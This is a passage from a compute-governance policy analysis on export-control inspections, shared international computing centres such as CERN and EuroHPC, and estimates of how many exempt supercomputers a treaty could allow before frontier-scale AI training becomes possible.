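American inspections became much weaker as exports grew. GAO reported in 1998 that visits to exported computers established where a machine was but not how its owner used it. China did not allow the visits. After the government loosened its rules in 1996, exporters had to decide for themselves whether a sale needed a licence, and licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. An IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine for a case in which seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

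Congress then required a visit to every computer above a certain speed in countries such as China and Russia. GAO found that officials had completed visits to 104 of the 390 machines exported in the 1998 financial year. All 104 results were favourable, but they are weak evidence about the 73% of machines that officials had not checked.

Modern chip licences have similar aims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes American licences for sales to China that require exporters to identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. These conditions concern who uses the chips, but a licence for a scientific cluster would also have to control what those users ran. That is closer to the 1980s safeguards and needs far more staff per machine.

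### Shared machines and their members

Goodman and colleagues proposed international computing centres as an alternative to exports. Researchers would submit detailed proposals, staff would supervise the work, and outside observers would monitor the system. The centres would start with fields of little military value, such as lattice QCD and ocean modelling, and admit more sensitive ones as trust grew.

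European institutions show how states can divide the costs and control:

| | CERN | ECMWF | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Particle accelerators | Weather forecasts and a supercomputer | Several supercomputers |
| Who pays | Members, according to national income | Members, according to national income | The EU and the countries hosting the machines |
| Who gets access | Experiments approved after scientific review | Mainly the centre's own forecasts, with a share of computing time for members | Projects chosen by scientific review, plus the host country's own users |

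EuroHPC paid half of JUPITER's roughly €500 million cost and receives half of its computing time. The host country controls the rest, so it would still have a national cluster under this model. CERN is closer to what an AI agreement would need because it belongs to an intergovernmental organisation in which each member state has one vote.

None of the three has the United States, China, Russia or India as a full member. An agreement would most need the United States and China, which already own four of the five exascale supercomputers. They would have little reason to exchange those for a share of a common machine unless the agreement restricted their own machines. Access can also end for political reasons. In 2024, CERN stopped most cooperation with Russian institutes over the war in Ukraine.

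One centre would fill up quickly. At ICON's record speed, a single 30-year climate simulation would occupy most of a JUPITER-sized machine for about 75 days, so the centre could complete fewer than five a year. On the earlier assumptions, generating configurations on a 96³ × 192 lattice would occupy about 2,600 accelerators for two and a half years, so a machine with 20,000 could run seven of these calculations at once. If the world had only one or two centres, whoever allocated their time would have to choose between climate science and particle physics, and countries without experienced modelling teams would probably win little machine time for either.

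Location matters because the host could seize the machine. Goodman and colleagues thought a centre in a NATO country would be least open to misuse, which would suit the United States but not China. A smaller neutral country would have less AI expertise and more to fear from other states. If it seized a machine with 20,000 H100s, it would need over six months to do 10^26 training operations, long enough for the other owners to respond.

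### How many exemptions before a frontier run?

Using 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed, as in the earlier supercomputer estimates, 90 days of training on one machine of 20,000 H100s comes to:

20,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 30% × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.6 × 10^25

Two such machines would stay just below 10^26 operations, and the third would pass it. The table also covers newer chips, and its last column is for a more efficient developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

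| Chips in each machine | Training by one machine in 90 days (16-bit) | Machines needed for 10^26 | Machines needed for 10^27 | Machines needed for 10^27 in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3 | 22 | 7 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The number of exemptions an agreement can permit therefore depends mostly on the size of the training run it is meant to prevent. If training runs become dangerous at 10^27 operations, 21 exempt H100 machines could be enough for the world's climate centres and physics laboratories. If they become dangerous at 10^26, the agreement can't exempt even one machine with newer chips.

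Machines at separate sites could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B over a connection of roughly 100 Mbit/s if they used methods that reduce communication. Machines in different countries could be combined this way only if their governments broke the agreement together, so a limit for each state or alliance makes more sense than a global one.

An exemption also caps breakout time, however strict the rest of the agreement is. Even if rewiring commercial pods took a year, a state with three exempted H100 machines could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 65 days, plus the time to clear the queue and prepare the software. Scher and Thiergart concede that a government could remove retrofitted limits. With full-speed windows, it would not need to, because the fast connection would already be in place.

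Chips that are fast only in 64-bit arithmetic would ease this conflict more than any inspection scheme, despite their drawbacks for lattice physicists. If H100s had no arithmetic faster than their standard 64-bit speed, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take 39 machines of 20,000 H100s each, running at half of peak speed. Without such chips, a licence would have to specify a machine's chips as well as its purpose, because replacing 20,000 H100s with the same number of Rubin GPUs would quadruple the machine's 16-bit training capacity.
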